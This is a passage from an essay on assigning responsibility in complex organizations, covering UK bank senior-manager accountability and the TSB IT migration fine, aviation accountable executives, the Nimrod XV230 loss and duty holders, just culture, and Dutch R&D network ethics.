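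The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes the regime's main parts. The regulators define a set of senior functions, such as chief executive, head of finance and chair of the risk committee, and must approve each person before they take one up. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the duties they answer for. The bank also keeps a responsibilities map, which shows how it is managed and who does what. Certain duties, including outsourcing and whistleblowing, are on a fixed list, and the bank must assign each of them to a senior manager. Aviation has a role similar to the senior manager, called the accountable executive.

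At the boiler company, a map like this might have shown who was supposed to pass information from customer service to the designers. But a map covers only the duties somebody thought of, and nobody there thought the 95-degree settings mattered.

Conduct rules apply to nearly all staff, who must act with integrity, show skill and care, and be open with the regulators. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control and within the rules, and to delegate sensibly. Below them is a larger group of staff who could do serious damage, and the bank itself must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs.

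If a bank breaks a rule, the regulators can penalize the senior manager responsible for that area for not taking the steps that a person in the post could reasonably be expected to take, without proving that the manager knew about the breach. This is not strict liability, because a manager who took reasonable steps has a complete defence even if the bank collapses. The regime changes the epistemic condition for responsibility, because it is much easier to show that managers should have known something when a document with their name on it makes finding out their job. Michael Teal, who told investigators that none of Boeing's engineers worked for him but all of them did, would have had trouble saying that under a similar regime.

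Causing a bank to fail is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years. A senior manager commits it by taking a decision that causes the failure, or by failing to prevent one, while aware of the risk. The manager's conduct must also fall far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that post. Nobody is known to have stood trial for it. Banks usually fail through many decisions over several years, so a prosecutor would again face the problem of many hands in having to pick out one decision and show that it caused the failure.

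### Why the regulator still has to prove its case

The commission wanted to go further and reverse the burden of proof. If a bank broke the rules, the responsible manager would be guilty of misconduct unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps. There is a good argument for this, because senior managers know what they did and control many of the records, whereas a regulator who arrives two years later may find only minutes recording that "the committee" agreed.

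Lawyers objected at once. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) compared reversing the burden of proof to changing the rules to win the game, and questioned whether it was fair when boards take the key decisions collectively. It also argued that the existing system of approving individuals had worked reasonably well for over ten years, an odd claim given that the financial crisis had happened under that system five years earlier.

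Parliament enacted the reversed burden of proof in 2013, but the Treasury abandoned it in October 2015, a few months before it was due to take effect. By then the Treasury planned to extend the regime to almost every financial firm, and argued that the reversed burden would be disproportionate for tens of thousands of firms, many of them small. Critics had also warned that presuming guilt might breach the right to a fair trial. Parliament then put the burden of proof on the regulators.

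The point about small firms is weak, since Parliament could have kept the reversal for banks alone. The better reason for dropping it is that it would have punished people for poor records. A careful executive who made decisions by telephone could have fared worse than a careless one who kept thorough records.

### TSB's migration

Most enforcement in finance concerns loans, sales or trading, but one case under the regime is about engineering. On the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its operations to a new computer platform. The data arrived safely, but customers could not access their accounts online or by telephone, and all 550 branches had problems. Going back to the old system was practically impossible. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers and was not fully resolved until December.

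The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, explains why the regulator fined him. No tribunal tested this account because he agreed to settle, but it is unusually detailed about what one executive did and didn't do.

TSB had split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 and still ran on Lloyds's computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bid for TSB in 2015, partly because it wanted to move TSB to a version of its own platform. Abarca ran SABIS, Sabadell's computing subsidiary in Spain, and began designing the proposal. That October he joined TSB, where he became responsible for supervising SABIS. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work.

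The migration was clearly Abarca's job, so the question afterwards was whether he had done enough. His responsibilities included designing and managing it, he was in charge of the relationship with SABIS, and TSB's risk register named him as the owner of the risk that migration would cause "operational instability".

| Date | What Abarca had seen | What the PRA thought he should have done |
|---|---|---|
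| October 2017 | Faults in the services that had already moved, some of which testing had missed, and slow recovery from them | Make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could deliver the rest |
| February 2018 | SABIS was still developing its system for managing suppliers | Find out how well SABIS tested, monitored and controlled its critical suppliers |
| 5 April 2018 | A letter in which SABIS expected to be ready but listed unfinished tests | Question the letter and establish which work was complete |
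| 17 April 2018 | The last tests were finished, and he had to report to the board | Get further formal assurance before vouching for SABIS |

The weakest point in Abarca's defence was the letter of 5 April, in which SABIS told him it felt "comfortable" about the remaining tests. SABIS had asked its four most critical suppliers only the day before to confirm that they were ready, and three had replied by the time it wrote to him. The fourth reply came on 10 April, the day TSB's board met to decide whether to give up its option of staying on a copy of the Lloyds system. Three of the four replies came with conditions, such as unfinished tasks or tests.

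Abarca did not ask for an updated letter. On 17 April he gave the board a single paragraph about SABIS's readiness, which ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." Neither the 972-page memo recommending the launch nor any other board paper included the letter, which was in an electronic data room with the other evidence. At NASA, someone had cut 18 pages on the O-rings to one chart. TSB's directors received far more material than that but still did not see the letter they needed.

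The PRA also criticized Abarca for not looking at the supply chain as a whole. Small risks add up here, as they did at Macondo. TSB classed 11 of the 85 suppliers as providing critical or important functions. If each of these independently had a 95 percent chance of being ready, the chance that all 11 were ready would be 57 percent.

The PRA's expectations of Abarca were modest. Reassessing SABIS would have taken time and might have delayed the launch again, but asking for a new letter would have taken one email. Like Michael Weeks at NASA, who went a year without an answer about the O-rings, Abarca needed little technical knowledge to see what was missing. The PRA described his conduct as "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his post. This standard is fairly generous, because it allows that two competent executives might have handled SABIS differently.

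### Was it fair to fine only him?

The PRA set the fine at 15 percent of Abarca's annual income of about £777,000, or £116,600, and reduced it to £81,620 with a 30 percent discount for settling. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. He had also helped bring about the decision to postpone the migration from November 2017, which suggests he was not determined to launch regardless of the risk.

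TSB was also fined £48.65 million and paid customers £32.7 million, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. But Abarca is the only individual whom the regulators fined over the migration, though many other people took part in it. Another senior manager shared responsibility for TSB's outsourcing. The bank's risk department warned in January 2018 that an April launch would depart from three of the principles meant to keep the migration safe. External consultants wrote more than 40 reports. The heads of the other business areas each signed an identically worded statement that their own area was ready, and the board approved the launch without asking to see the letter behind Abarca's paragraph.

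Unlike Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe, Abarca had real authority over what he was blamed for and was very well paid to exercise it, so he was not a moral crumple zone. The directors could also reasonably rely on him for a good deal, since that was why they asked him to vouch for SABIS. Still, at least one of them might have asked why he was satisfied. With a clear statement of responsibilities, investigators know where to start, but they risk stopping there too. The PRA itself holds that individual accountability does not replace the board's responsibility.

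The fine is also weaker evidence than it seems of how much Abarca contributed to the disaster. The technical causes were mostly faults in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA found that his failings "contributed significantly" to the disruption, but it did not show that better questions would have prevented it. SABIS might have replied with a second confident letter. This doesn't matter under the conduct rule, because failing to take reasonable steps is itself the breach. Abarca therefore can't defend himself by arguing that the migration would have failed anyway, but finding him in breach doesn't establish his share of the outcome.

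In *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, the law firm Macfarlanes noted another limit. The PRA had made direct findings about Abarca's own assurance to the board, so it was still unclear how far a senior manager is liable for mistakes made by the people he or she supervises.

### Has behaviour changed?

The PRA thinks the regime has changed behaviour in the industry for the better. It surveyed 140 firms for its 2020 evaluation, and 94 percent of the senior managers who replied agreed. The PRA advised some caution about the results because it regulates the firms it surveyed. Reid objected in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that these firms made up less than 10 percent of the about 1,500 institutions. The sample size seems to me the smaller problem.

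A sample of 120 replies is enough to distinguish 94 percent from 50 percent, but a larger sample would not make people more comfortable telling their supervisor that its rules don't work.

A survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, is better evidence because it asked employees about their bosses. The share who agreed that senior leaders in their organization take responsibility, "especially if things go wrong", rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. But the survey covered a widening group of staff, and the regime began at every bank on the same day, which left no unaffected banks for comparison. UK Finance's *SMCR*, a trade association's review after three years, found that senior managers clearly understood what they could have to answer for, though some UK Finance members were more critical.

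The commission also hoped for more than an understanding of personal liability. The legal scholar Hickman (2022) notes in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* that the commission wanted bank culture to change, and that all its witnesses agreed this was needed. Like the PRA, academic researchers have difficulty judging the regime's effect on culture, because culture is hard to measure and other reforms, such as rules on bonuses, arrived in the same years.

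The record on sanctions is weaker. Between January 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and the cases it finished mostly concerned conduct under the older rules. Macfarlanes counted 47 open FCA investigations into senior managers in April 2022 and expected more fines within two years. Not every investigation leads to a penalty, however, and the best-known penalties concerned one man's own actions, so they have little to do with the problem of many hands. In 2018 the regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and the FCA later banned him over a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

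Banks have to notify the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers, out of roughly 7,850 senior posts, and 104 about certified staff. It called the number modest. Between 2014 and 2018, firms also reported nearly 400 serious incidents that led them to cut a responsible person's variable pay. This suggests that banks were readier to cut someone's pay than to record a breach against them. It doesn't prove that they were failing to report breaches, because the two periods only partly overlap and a bank can cut a bonus without finding a breach. The PRA could not show that the regime had made pay cuts larger or more frequent.

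Sanctions might be rare because the regime makes managers more careful, but they might equally be rare because breaches go unreported or are hard to prove. Approval figures are also hard to interpret. By 2020 the PRA had never formally rejected a candidate, but firms withdrew 98 applications in the year to September, some probably because they expected a rejection.

Another complaint is that people who may have to prove their diligence will collect documents instead of thinking. There is little systematic evidence on this, but TSB looks like an example. The regime had been in force for two years, and the bank had a grid of assurance questions, a data room, signed statements and those 972 pages. Abarca's fine should discourage this, since he had a document to point to and the PRA held that he had relied on it too much. It is hard to know whether other executives drew that lesson or decided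 to get more detailed letters.

### A lighter regime, and AI

In *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025), HM Treasury proposed to reduce the regime's burden on firms "without undermining its overall effect". One proposal was to take the certification part out of legislation so that the regulators could replace it with something lighter. This would be a tolerable loss in dealing with the problem of many hands, because the annual certificates do much less than the statements of responsibilities to settle who answers for what.

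Banks are handing more decisions to AI, and the regulators have chosen to rely on existing rules instead of writing new ones. DLA Piper's *Financial Services in Focus* explains that, under the FCA's approach, a senior manager accountable for a business area is also responsible for the use of AI in it, while the heads of operations and risk are responsible for technology, including AI.

Senior managers' responsibilities can overlap under the regime. Suppose a bank buys a model that assesses loan applications, and it wrongly turns down thousands of people. The head of lending used the model, the head of operations installed it and the head of risk approved the controls. All three could be responsible, and each could say that the main failure was in someone else's area. The regime can work in such a case only if the bank has written down beforehand what each of them had to check.

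In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the regulators were doing too little to manage AI risks. According to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026), witnesses had called the FCA's approach "reactive" and found that it gave them "little practical clarity". In its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on, among other things, how much assurance senior managers need to defend themselves over harm caused through AI.

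The FCA's Mills Review, led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills, followed in July and looked at how AI might change retail finance by 2030. International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase* lists the review's seven recommendations, one of which is to monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the rules to them. The FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, said that relying on the Senior Managers Regime and firms' general duty to consumers had been "critical" to keeping pace with the technology.

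On 19 October the FCA issued *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice from its supervision and its testing schemes. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, names governance and accountability as one of its three main subjects. The FCA met the committee's deadline, but in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle complained that the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects.

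The FCA added a page on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on 24 November. As Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported, the FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. This makes clear who is accountable, which the law doesn't do for most companies that develop AI, and some people want to copy the regime for those companies. But it leaves open what counts as a reasonable step when a bank can't inspect the model it has bought.

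In the TSB case, the PRA wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", and it expected Abarca to check the basis for a supplier's assurance. A bank executive who receives a letter from an AI company stating that its agent is safe should presumably ask which tests the company has finished, what the results were, and whether anything has changed since.

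## Aviation: accountable executives, duty holders and protected reporting

Aviation regulators also make companies name the person who answers for safety, and they require that person to have authority over funding. In the United States, an airline must identify an accountable executive. Under the FAA's definition, this person has final authority over operations under the airline's certificate, controls the money and staff they need, and keeps ultimate responsibility for their safety. An airline therefore can't give the title to a safety director who has to ask someone else for funds. European Union rules call the equivalent person an accountable manager, who must have the authority to ensure that the airline can pay for all its activities and carry them out as the law requires.

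The accountable executive also answers for the airline's safety management system, a set of routines for finding hazards, judging how likely and serious their effects are, reducing the risk, and checking that the remedy worked. Under the FAA's *14 CFR Part 5*, the executive signs the safety policy, regularly reviews the company's safety performance, and orders changes when it falls short. Other managers must look for hazards in their own areas and advise the executive on how well the system is working.

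Someone with these powers can hardly plead compulsion. Under such a rule, the boiler company's executive could not have blamed the cost target for leaving no money for a better spring, because the executive would have controlled that target. Ignorance is a more plausible excuse, because the head of an airline can't inspect every part, and a manager's advice can lose its most important detail as it moves up the organization, as the O-ring analysis did at NASA.

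British bank regulators worry more than aviation regulators do about executives who don't know of a problem. A bank's senior manager must be able to show that they took reasonable steps, while an aviation accountable executive must be able to pay for safety. The bank rules therefore deal better with the excuse "I didn't know", and the aviation rules with "I didn't have the money". A bank's head of technology may have asked all the right questions but had a budget that somebody else set, and an airline's chief executive may control all the spending but never hear about a part that is about to fail. Regulators could reasonably require executives in both industries to show reasonable steps and to control the budget for safety.

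### The 2024 rule for manufacturers

The FAA (2024) extended its requirement for safety management systems, which already applied to US airlines, to charter and commuter airlines, air tour operators and certain aircraft manufacturers. Congress had ordered the change for manufacturers after the 737 MAX crashes. According to the summary in Justia's *Federal Aviation Administration April 26, 2024* (2024), the rule covers companies that build an aircraft or other product whose design they own or license, and companies that license their designs to others.

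The rule covers Boeing, which must therefore name someone who controls both the money and the engineers. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, would not have qualified, because no engineers reported to him. The rule doesn't cover firms that only make parts for another company's design. The NTSB (2024) welcomed the rule but called for more action to protect all passengers. Companies got between one and three years to comply, so the last deadlines fall in 2027. It is too early to say whether the rule has made aircraft safer.

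### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Britain's armed forces adopted a similar idea after losing an aircraft whose safety had been the responsibility of three organizations. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people aboard. The fire was in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

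The defence secretary asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a very hot air duct (executive summary, available as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). The manufacturers had created this danger in stages, by fitting the duct in about 1969, adding to it in about 1979, and installing a permanent refuelling system in about 1989.

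The Nimrod's safety case gave the Ministry of Defence a good chance to find the problem. From 2002 the ministry's regulations required a safety case for each military aircraft, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the aircraft was safe for its intended use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases and the ministry's Nimrod project team the third, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

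BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", among them Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the task and did not read BAE's reports carefully. The team later classed H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave told a conference of nuclear engineers that hardly anyone at the Nimrods' base knew the safety case existed (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017).

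Each organization could shift responsibility to another. BAE could say that its customer would deal with the open hazards. The project team could cite the manufacturer's analysis and an independent adviser's signature, and QinetiQ's staff could say that nobody had settled what their job was. All three also assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

Three independent checks that each catch a hazard nine times in ten will all miss it once in a thousand times. If the second and third checkers trust the first, they will miss it once in ten. On paper the Nimrod had independent checks, but in practice they gave about as much protection as a single check, or less, given how much BAE had left unfinished.

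None of this looks like a responsibility gap. Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss, and it is reasonable to expect someone who signs for a report to read it. BAE replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, but BAE should have assessed the hot duct properly whether or not it started this fire.

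### Ten names

Civil air accident investigators normally look for causes and leave blame to others, but Haddon-Cave's terms of reference required him to assess "where responsibility lies for any failures", as quoted on a critic's website, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*. He directed significant criticism at ten people: three managers at BAE, three members of the project team, two managers at QinetiQ and two successive Chiefs of Defence Logistics, the officers in charge of supporting military equipment in service. According to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, he wrote that he had named people only where this was "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest".

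In a chapter titled *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, Haddon-Cave held the two chiefs responsible for years of reorganization and for pursuing a 20 percent cut in costs, which had distracted their staff from safety. Neither chief had anything to do with Hazard H73. This is design responsibility in Thompson's sense, and inquiries rarely name the people who bear it. George Baber, who led the project team, said he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that such pressures partly explained Baber's failures but did not think they excused them.

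Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, takes the names as proof that the inquiry was independent, although it used the ministry's premises and some of its staff. The names do show that Haddon-Cave was willing to embarrass the ministry, but it is harder to establish whether he blamed the right people. The critic accuses him online of disregarding evidence, and this matters most for the two chiefs. If safety standards were already slipping before the 1998 defence review, where his account of the decline begins, the chiefs inherited some of the problems he blamed them for.

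The list is also uneven, because it includes nobody who designed the duct or the refuelling system, and no minister, although Haddon-Cave traced the financial pressure to the government's 1998 review. The ten also received publicity without a trial. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* grouped them together, though Haddon-Cave had accused some of being party to misleading a customer and others of failing to check.

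Thompson would not have required the names, and the executive summary lists the ten only by their posts. Listing posts alone would probably have been enough to guide the reforms, but omitting the names would have protected hardly anyone, since a project team has only one leader and anybody in the ministry could have identified that person.

### Duty holders

Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry of Defence identify a duty holder at each of three levels of command. The ministry agreed, and in April 2010 it set up a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Under the ministry's *RA 1020*, the head of each service is its senior duty holder and appoints the other two levels. Operating duty holders are senior officers responsible for particular aircraft, and delivery duty holders usually command an air station. Appointees must have experience of supervising flying and must formally accept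 the responsibility.

The operating duty holder owns the safety case, which is the clearest response to what went wrong with the Nimrod. Contractors and project teams still supply much of the evidence, but one officer has a personal legal duty to ensure that the risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. If the officer can't demonstrate that, routine flying has to stop. Commanders may not try to influence this judgment. In an operation, a commander can order an aircraft to fly beyond the duty holder's limits, but then accepts the risk and has to justify the decision.

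Under the rule, a duty holder's safety objection to a plan also stays in the planning documents until someone resolves it. Only a named person of at least two-star rank can overrule it during budgeting, and even then the duty holder does not have to accept the risk. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the engineers' objection was dropped when Kilminster read the new recommendation to NASA. But the British rule would not preserve an ordinary engineer's objection either, unless a duty holder took it up.

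The weak point in the duty holder system is money. The rule says that operating duty holders should have all the "levers" they need, but it also describes them requesting resources in the annual budget and being refused. An airline's accountable executive can pay for a repair, but a duty holder who can't get the money may have to choose between grounding the aircraft and accepting the risk. The power to stop flying gives duty holders some leverage when they ask for money, but they can't use it over every worn part.

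A few years after the loss of the Nimrod, an external panel audited the reforms and found the duty-holder structure in place. In *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, the panel also noted that the ministry still had to clarify responsibilities between duty holders and their supporting organizations, the boundary where the Nimrod's safety case had gone wrong.

### Which mistakes go unpunished

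Duty holders and accountable executives depend on other people to tell them what is wrong. In 1998 a review team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do as much as before with far fewer people and fewer working aircraft. In the notes of a meeting about its report, the concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". In his 2013 speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave mentioned an often-quoted ratio of about 600 small errors or deviations to one accident. The exact figure is doubtful, but if it is even roughly right, a company whose staff report half of them gets about 300 warnings per accident. If fear of punishment cuts reporting to one in twenty, it gets about 30.

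Protecting people who report mistakes is often called just culture. Regulation 376/2014 (European Union, 2014) defines it as a culture in which "front-line operators or other persons" are not punished for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. An employer may not penalize a worker on the basis of an occurrence report that the worker wrote or is mentioned in.

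Under Article 16, *Protection of the information source*, a person loses protection in two cases. The first is wilful misconduct. The second is conduct that shows a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a "profound failure of professional responsibility", and that causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

Suppose a mechanic on a night shift fits the wrong bolt because two storage bins look alike, notices the mistake the next day and reports it. The airline can't discipline him for what he reported, and it can relabel the bins. If he had knowingly signed for an inspection he never made, he would lose the protection. A mechanic who works from memory because everyone on the shift does so is a harder case. He broke a rule deliberately, but punishing him would teach the others to hide a habit the airline needs to know about.

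The threshold is high enough to protect much ordinary carelessness. The mechanic with the wrong bolt may deserve some blame, since he could have checked the label. Just culture does not deny this, but it lets blameworthy people go unpunished because the information they report is worth more than the punishment. The mechanic still owes an account of what happened, which his report provides.

This protection is limited in court. The regulation leaves national criminal law in place, and a European declaration on just culture, published by the European Union Agency for Railways (2022), states that the declaration does not override judicial proceedings. Each organization must write its own internal rules after consulting staff representatives. The European Commission reviewed the regulation's first five years and found that companies were submitting more reports but that the just culture provisions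 had been difficult to apply. The increase in reports is weak evidence that people trust the protection, because the regulation also made many reports compulsory.

### Blame at the top, protection below

Letting mistakes go unpunished weakens incentives and can be unfair to victims, but punishing someone discourages others from speaking up. In a master's thesis on just culture, Rudy Pont warns that blaming people for honest mistakes may stop them reporting, and he quotes an argument that prosecution leaves the dangerous conditions in place until another person ends up in the same situation.

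Aviation's arrangement probably works well for small errors that come to light before an accident, because the person who knows about the problem and the person who can fix it both have a reason to deal with it. The mechanic can report the bolt without fear, and the accountable executive has to pay for new bins. If another mechanic makes the same mistake a year later, investigators can ask the executive what happened to the first report.

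The European definition can cover people in the middle of an organization, but it works less well there because it was not written with them in mind. Eight of the ten people named in the Nimrod Review were neither at the top nor on the flight line. They were managers and specialists who passed work to one another. Someone who signs a safety case without reading it has clearly failed in a professional duty, yet could argue that the risk was not "obvious" to someone who had not read about it. For Thompson, that ignorance would be negligent and no excuse. A company's internal rules should likewise treat signing an unread document as serious misconduct in itself.

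Executives may also come to dislike reports, since each one makes it harder to claim later that they did not know. The duty to review safety performance regularly helps, because an executive who avoids these reviews is already breaking the rule. But executives also make honest mistakes, and if they expect punishment for every bad outcome, they will have the same motive to hide problems that just culture was supposed to remove for mechanics. It makes more sense to hold them accountable for how they responded to the warnings they received and whether they made it easy for people to raise them.

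A company cannot guarantee that an employee who reports a mistake won't be prosecuted. After the Macondo blowout, prosecutors charged the two supervisors closest to the last mistake, and in Europe an airline's internal rules would not prevent similar charges after a crash. A mechanic who reports fitting the wrong bolt can expect to keep his job if the flight was safe, but he may want to speak to a lawyer before reporting it if the aircraft crashed.

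## Dutch research projects: dividing responsibility fairly and effectively

Someone at the top of an airline or a bank has the authority to name an accountable executive. When several universities, companies and public bodies develop a technology together, often nobody has that authority. Each partner has its own budget and reasons for taking part, and can refuse tasks it doesn't want. According to *Filling the Network Gap in Research Ethics*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, ethicists have written a great deal about individual researchers and about technology's effects on society, but too little about the research networks in between.

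Philosophers from Delft University of Technology studied two such projects while the engineers were still at work. Nobody had been hurt, so the philosophers could ask who should do what instead of whom to blame.

### A risk between the laboratory and the sewage works

Conventional sewage works take up a lot of land, partly because the bacteria that clean the water form loose flakes, which sink slowly. A Delft laboratory was growing the bacteria in dense granules that sink much faster. Its researchers wanted to scale up from a three-litre reactor to a 1,500-litre pilot plant and then a full-size works, although nobody had yet proved how the granules formed.

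Five organizations took part. The laboratory did the basic research, and the engineering firm DHV ran the pilot plant and hoped to sell the technology. Two funding bodies paid for the work, and a water board, one of the regional authorities that treat Dutch sewage, hosted the pilot plant. A supervisory committee met to discuss progress, but its members used it to negotiate, and it had no authority to give orders.

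*A Network Approach for Distinguishing Ethical Issues in Research and Development* (Zwart, van de Poel and colleagues, 2006) describes a session of ten professionals on 13 September 2004. Five were researchers, including two from outside the project. Zwart and colleagues counted the other five as users. Four of these came from water boards and one from a funding body the boards had set up. Using networked computers, the group listed 83 issues and cut them to 17 risks. They scored each risk for probability and impact, then said at which stage of the project somebody should deal with it.

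One of the 17 risks was "secondary emissions", pollutants in the treated water that the law did not yet limit. Four of the five users assigned these to the research stage, while three of the five researchers assigned them to a stage for which researchers were not responsible. Zwart and colleagues conclude that nobody assumed responsibility for this risk. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because one user and two researchers answered differently, but most people on each side clearly expected the other to deal with it. By contrast, all parties claimed responsibility for problems with processing the sludge, which the group had rated among the smallest risks.

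The researchers argued that worrying about every side effect is unproductive when you are trying to get a new process to work at all. The water boards concentrated on the existing legal limits because they had to meet them. Many people also assumed that the new process would behave much like the old one.

The two groups even used the same word, *beheersbaarheid*, which can mean either "controllability" or "manageability", for different concerns about the granules. The researchers wanted to know which variables controlled the granules, while the water boards wanted a plant that kept running when the incoming sewage changed. They could have agreed that somebody must look after *beheersbaarheid* and still have neglected one of these concerns.

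The philosophers pointed out that nobody had been trying to find out whether the secondary emissions were dangerous. DHV and the university then applied for money to study them, and the team did the research.

### Three reasons for giving someone a task

Doorn's doctoral thesis, *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (2011), returns to the sewage project and distinguishes three rationales for making someone responsible. The first looks at what people deserve, the second at what victims are owed, and the third at what prevents harm. Suppose a full-size sewage works opens without any tests for secondary emissions, and the treated water harms nearby farmers. Who should have done the tests?

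On the first rationale, people are responsible only if they deserve blame. Like Thompson, Doorn requires causation, knowledge and freedom, but adds that the person must have been of sound mind and have broken some norm. The researchers left the question open but did not build or run the works. DHV and the water board did, but they had relied on the researchers. Doorn concludes that probably nobody meets all five conditions, so nobody had a strong incentive to do the tests. This seems too lenient towards the researchers, who probably deserve blame if anyone does, because they knew that the data were missing.

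The second rationale starts from people's right not to be harmed by others. Whoever causes harm has to repair it, whether or not they were at fault, and people must agree to a risk before they are exposed to it. This makes the water board responsible, because it releases the water. Everyone in the project already agreed that the board would be legally liable. That gives the board a good reason to demand tests, but it might also decide that the old process is safer for its budget. If every farmer has to consent, any one of them can stop the works.

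Under the third rationale, the task goes to whoever can do it best. DHV and the university had the pilot plant, the expertise and a way to raise the money, so they should do the tests, and they did. Doorn thinks this approach suits engineers, who usually care more about solving a problem than about whose fault it is.

The three answers conflict less than they seem to, because "responsible" has several senses. For example, the water board can owe the farmers compensation even if DHV had the task of testing the water. But there is a conflict when the people best able to do a job think it is unfair to give it to them. A laboratory scientist may be the best person to test for twenty pollutants and still reasonably object to spending two years on it while the company collects the profits.

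Ignoring the objection can also make the arrangement less effective. Doorn gives the example of a group that votes to have the same person take the minutes at every meeting. Somebody always has the job, but the minutes eventually get worse because that person resents it. Conversely, if nobody ever has to do more than they deserve, some jobs will be left undone.

### A procedure for people who disagree about fairness

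Doorn looks for a fair way to reach a decision instead of choosing one of these rationales for everyone. She takes two ideas from the American philosopher John Rawls, who wanted to explain how citizens with different religions and moral views could accept the same basic rules.

The first is *wide reflective equilibrium*, in which a person compares her judgments about particular cases, her general moral principles, and the wider theories behind them. Where these conflict, she revises whichever seems weakest until they fit together. For example, an engineer might believe that people should do only what their job description says, but also feel sure that a colleague who notices a faulty sensor should report it, even if sensors are not his job. She might give up her judgment about the sensor, but she will more likely conclude that job descriptions cover only part of what people owe each other.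 She may then have to rethink her broader theory that all duties come from agreements.

The second idea is *overlapping consensus*. Someone else may reach a quite different equilibrium, for example by judging everything by its consequences. If both people's views support giving the sensor tests to the hardware team, they agree about that task for different reasons.

In a project team, the procedure runs roughly as follows.

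1. The team lists the tasks that somebody has to do.
2. Each member privately assigns every task to a part of the project, or marks it as outside the project.
3. The members discuss their disagreements and the conditions under which it is fair to give someone a task. They should offer reasons that colleagues with other moral views could accept.
4. Everyone assigns the tasks again.
5. Each member asks whether the result fits his or her own principles and judgments. If it does for everyone, the team has an overlapping consensus.

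The last step distinguishes a consensus from a bargain. A company that agrees to do safety tests in return for a patent may not have accepted that the tests are its job, and may neglect them once it has the patent.

Van de Poel and Zwart, whose work Doorn uses, add two requirements in *Reflective equilibrium in R&D networks* (2010). The members should learn from each other, to the point of questioning their own aims, and the discussion should include everyone with a reasonable stake in it. Zwart and colleagues also suggest that the division of responsibility should leave no gaps. This needs a separate check because a team can sincerely agree on a division that omits something important.

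### Trying it on a health monitor

Doorn tested the approach on ALwEN, a project to monitor patients at home with wireless sensors on their bodies and in their rooms. The example application was for people with a chronic lung disease. Several universities, twelve small and medium-sized companies, two industrial research institutes and a clinical research centre worked on the project. Doorn followed it for about two years from September 2008 and interviewed 13 people from the partner organizations.

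The project had promised to make its technology socially acceptable, but the partners had different ideas of what this meant. The engineers thought that experts, meaning the clinical researchers and perhaps the ethicist, would decide whether it was acceptable. The clinical researchers thought it would be acceptable if patients used it. So the engineers were waiting for the clinical researchers to judge the technology, while the clinical researchers were waiting to see whether patients used it, but the project involved hardly any patients.

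Doorn used the interviews to draw up eight tasks, such as deciding how secure the system had to be, settling who could see the data, tracking risks, and making sure that patients were able and willing to use the system. Eight project members then met for a workshop. Four led parts of the project, and the others were a postdoctoral researcher, a doctoral student, a systems architect and a researcher from the clinical centre. They typed their comments anonymously and assigned the tasks twice, before and after a discussion.

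In the first round, participants scattered the tasks over many parts of the project, and some thought most of them lay outside it. In the second round, they placed nearly all the tasks inside the project and assigned more of them to the project management and the clinical partners. Some participants said they had realized that nobody was dealing properly with certain issues. Soon afterwards, the team met to plan clinical tests and made more concrete attempts to involve patients.

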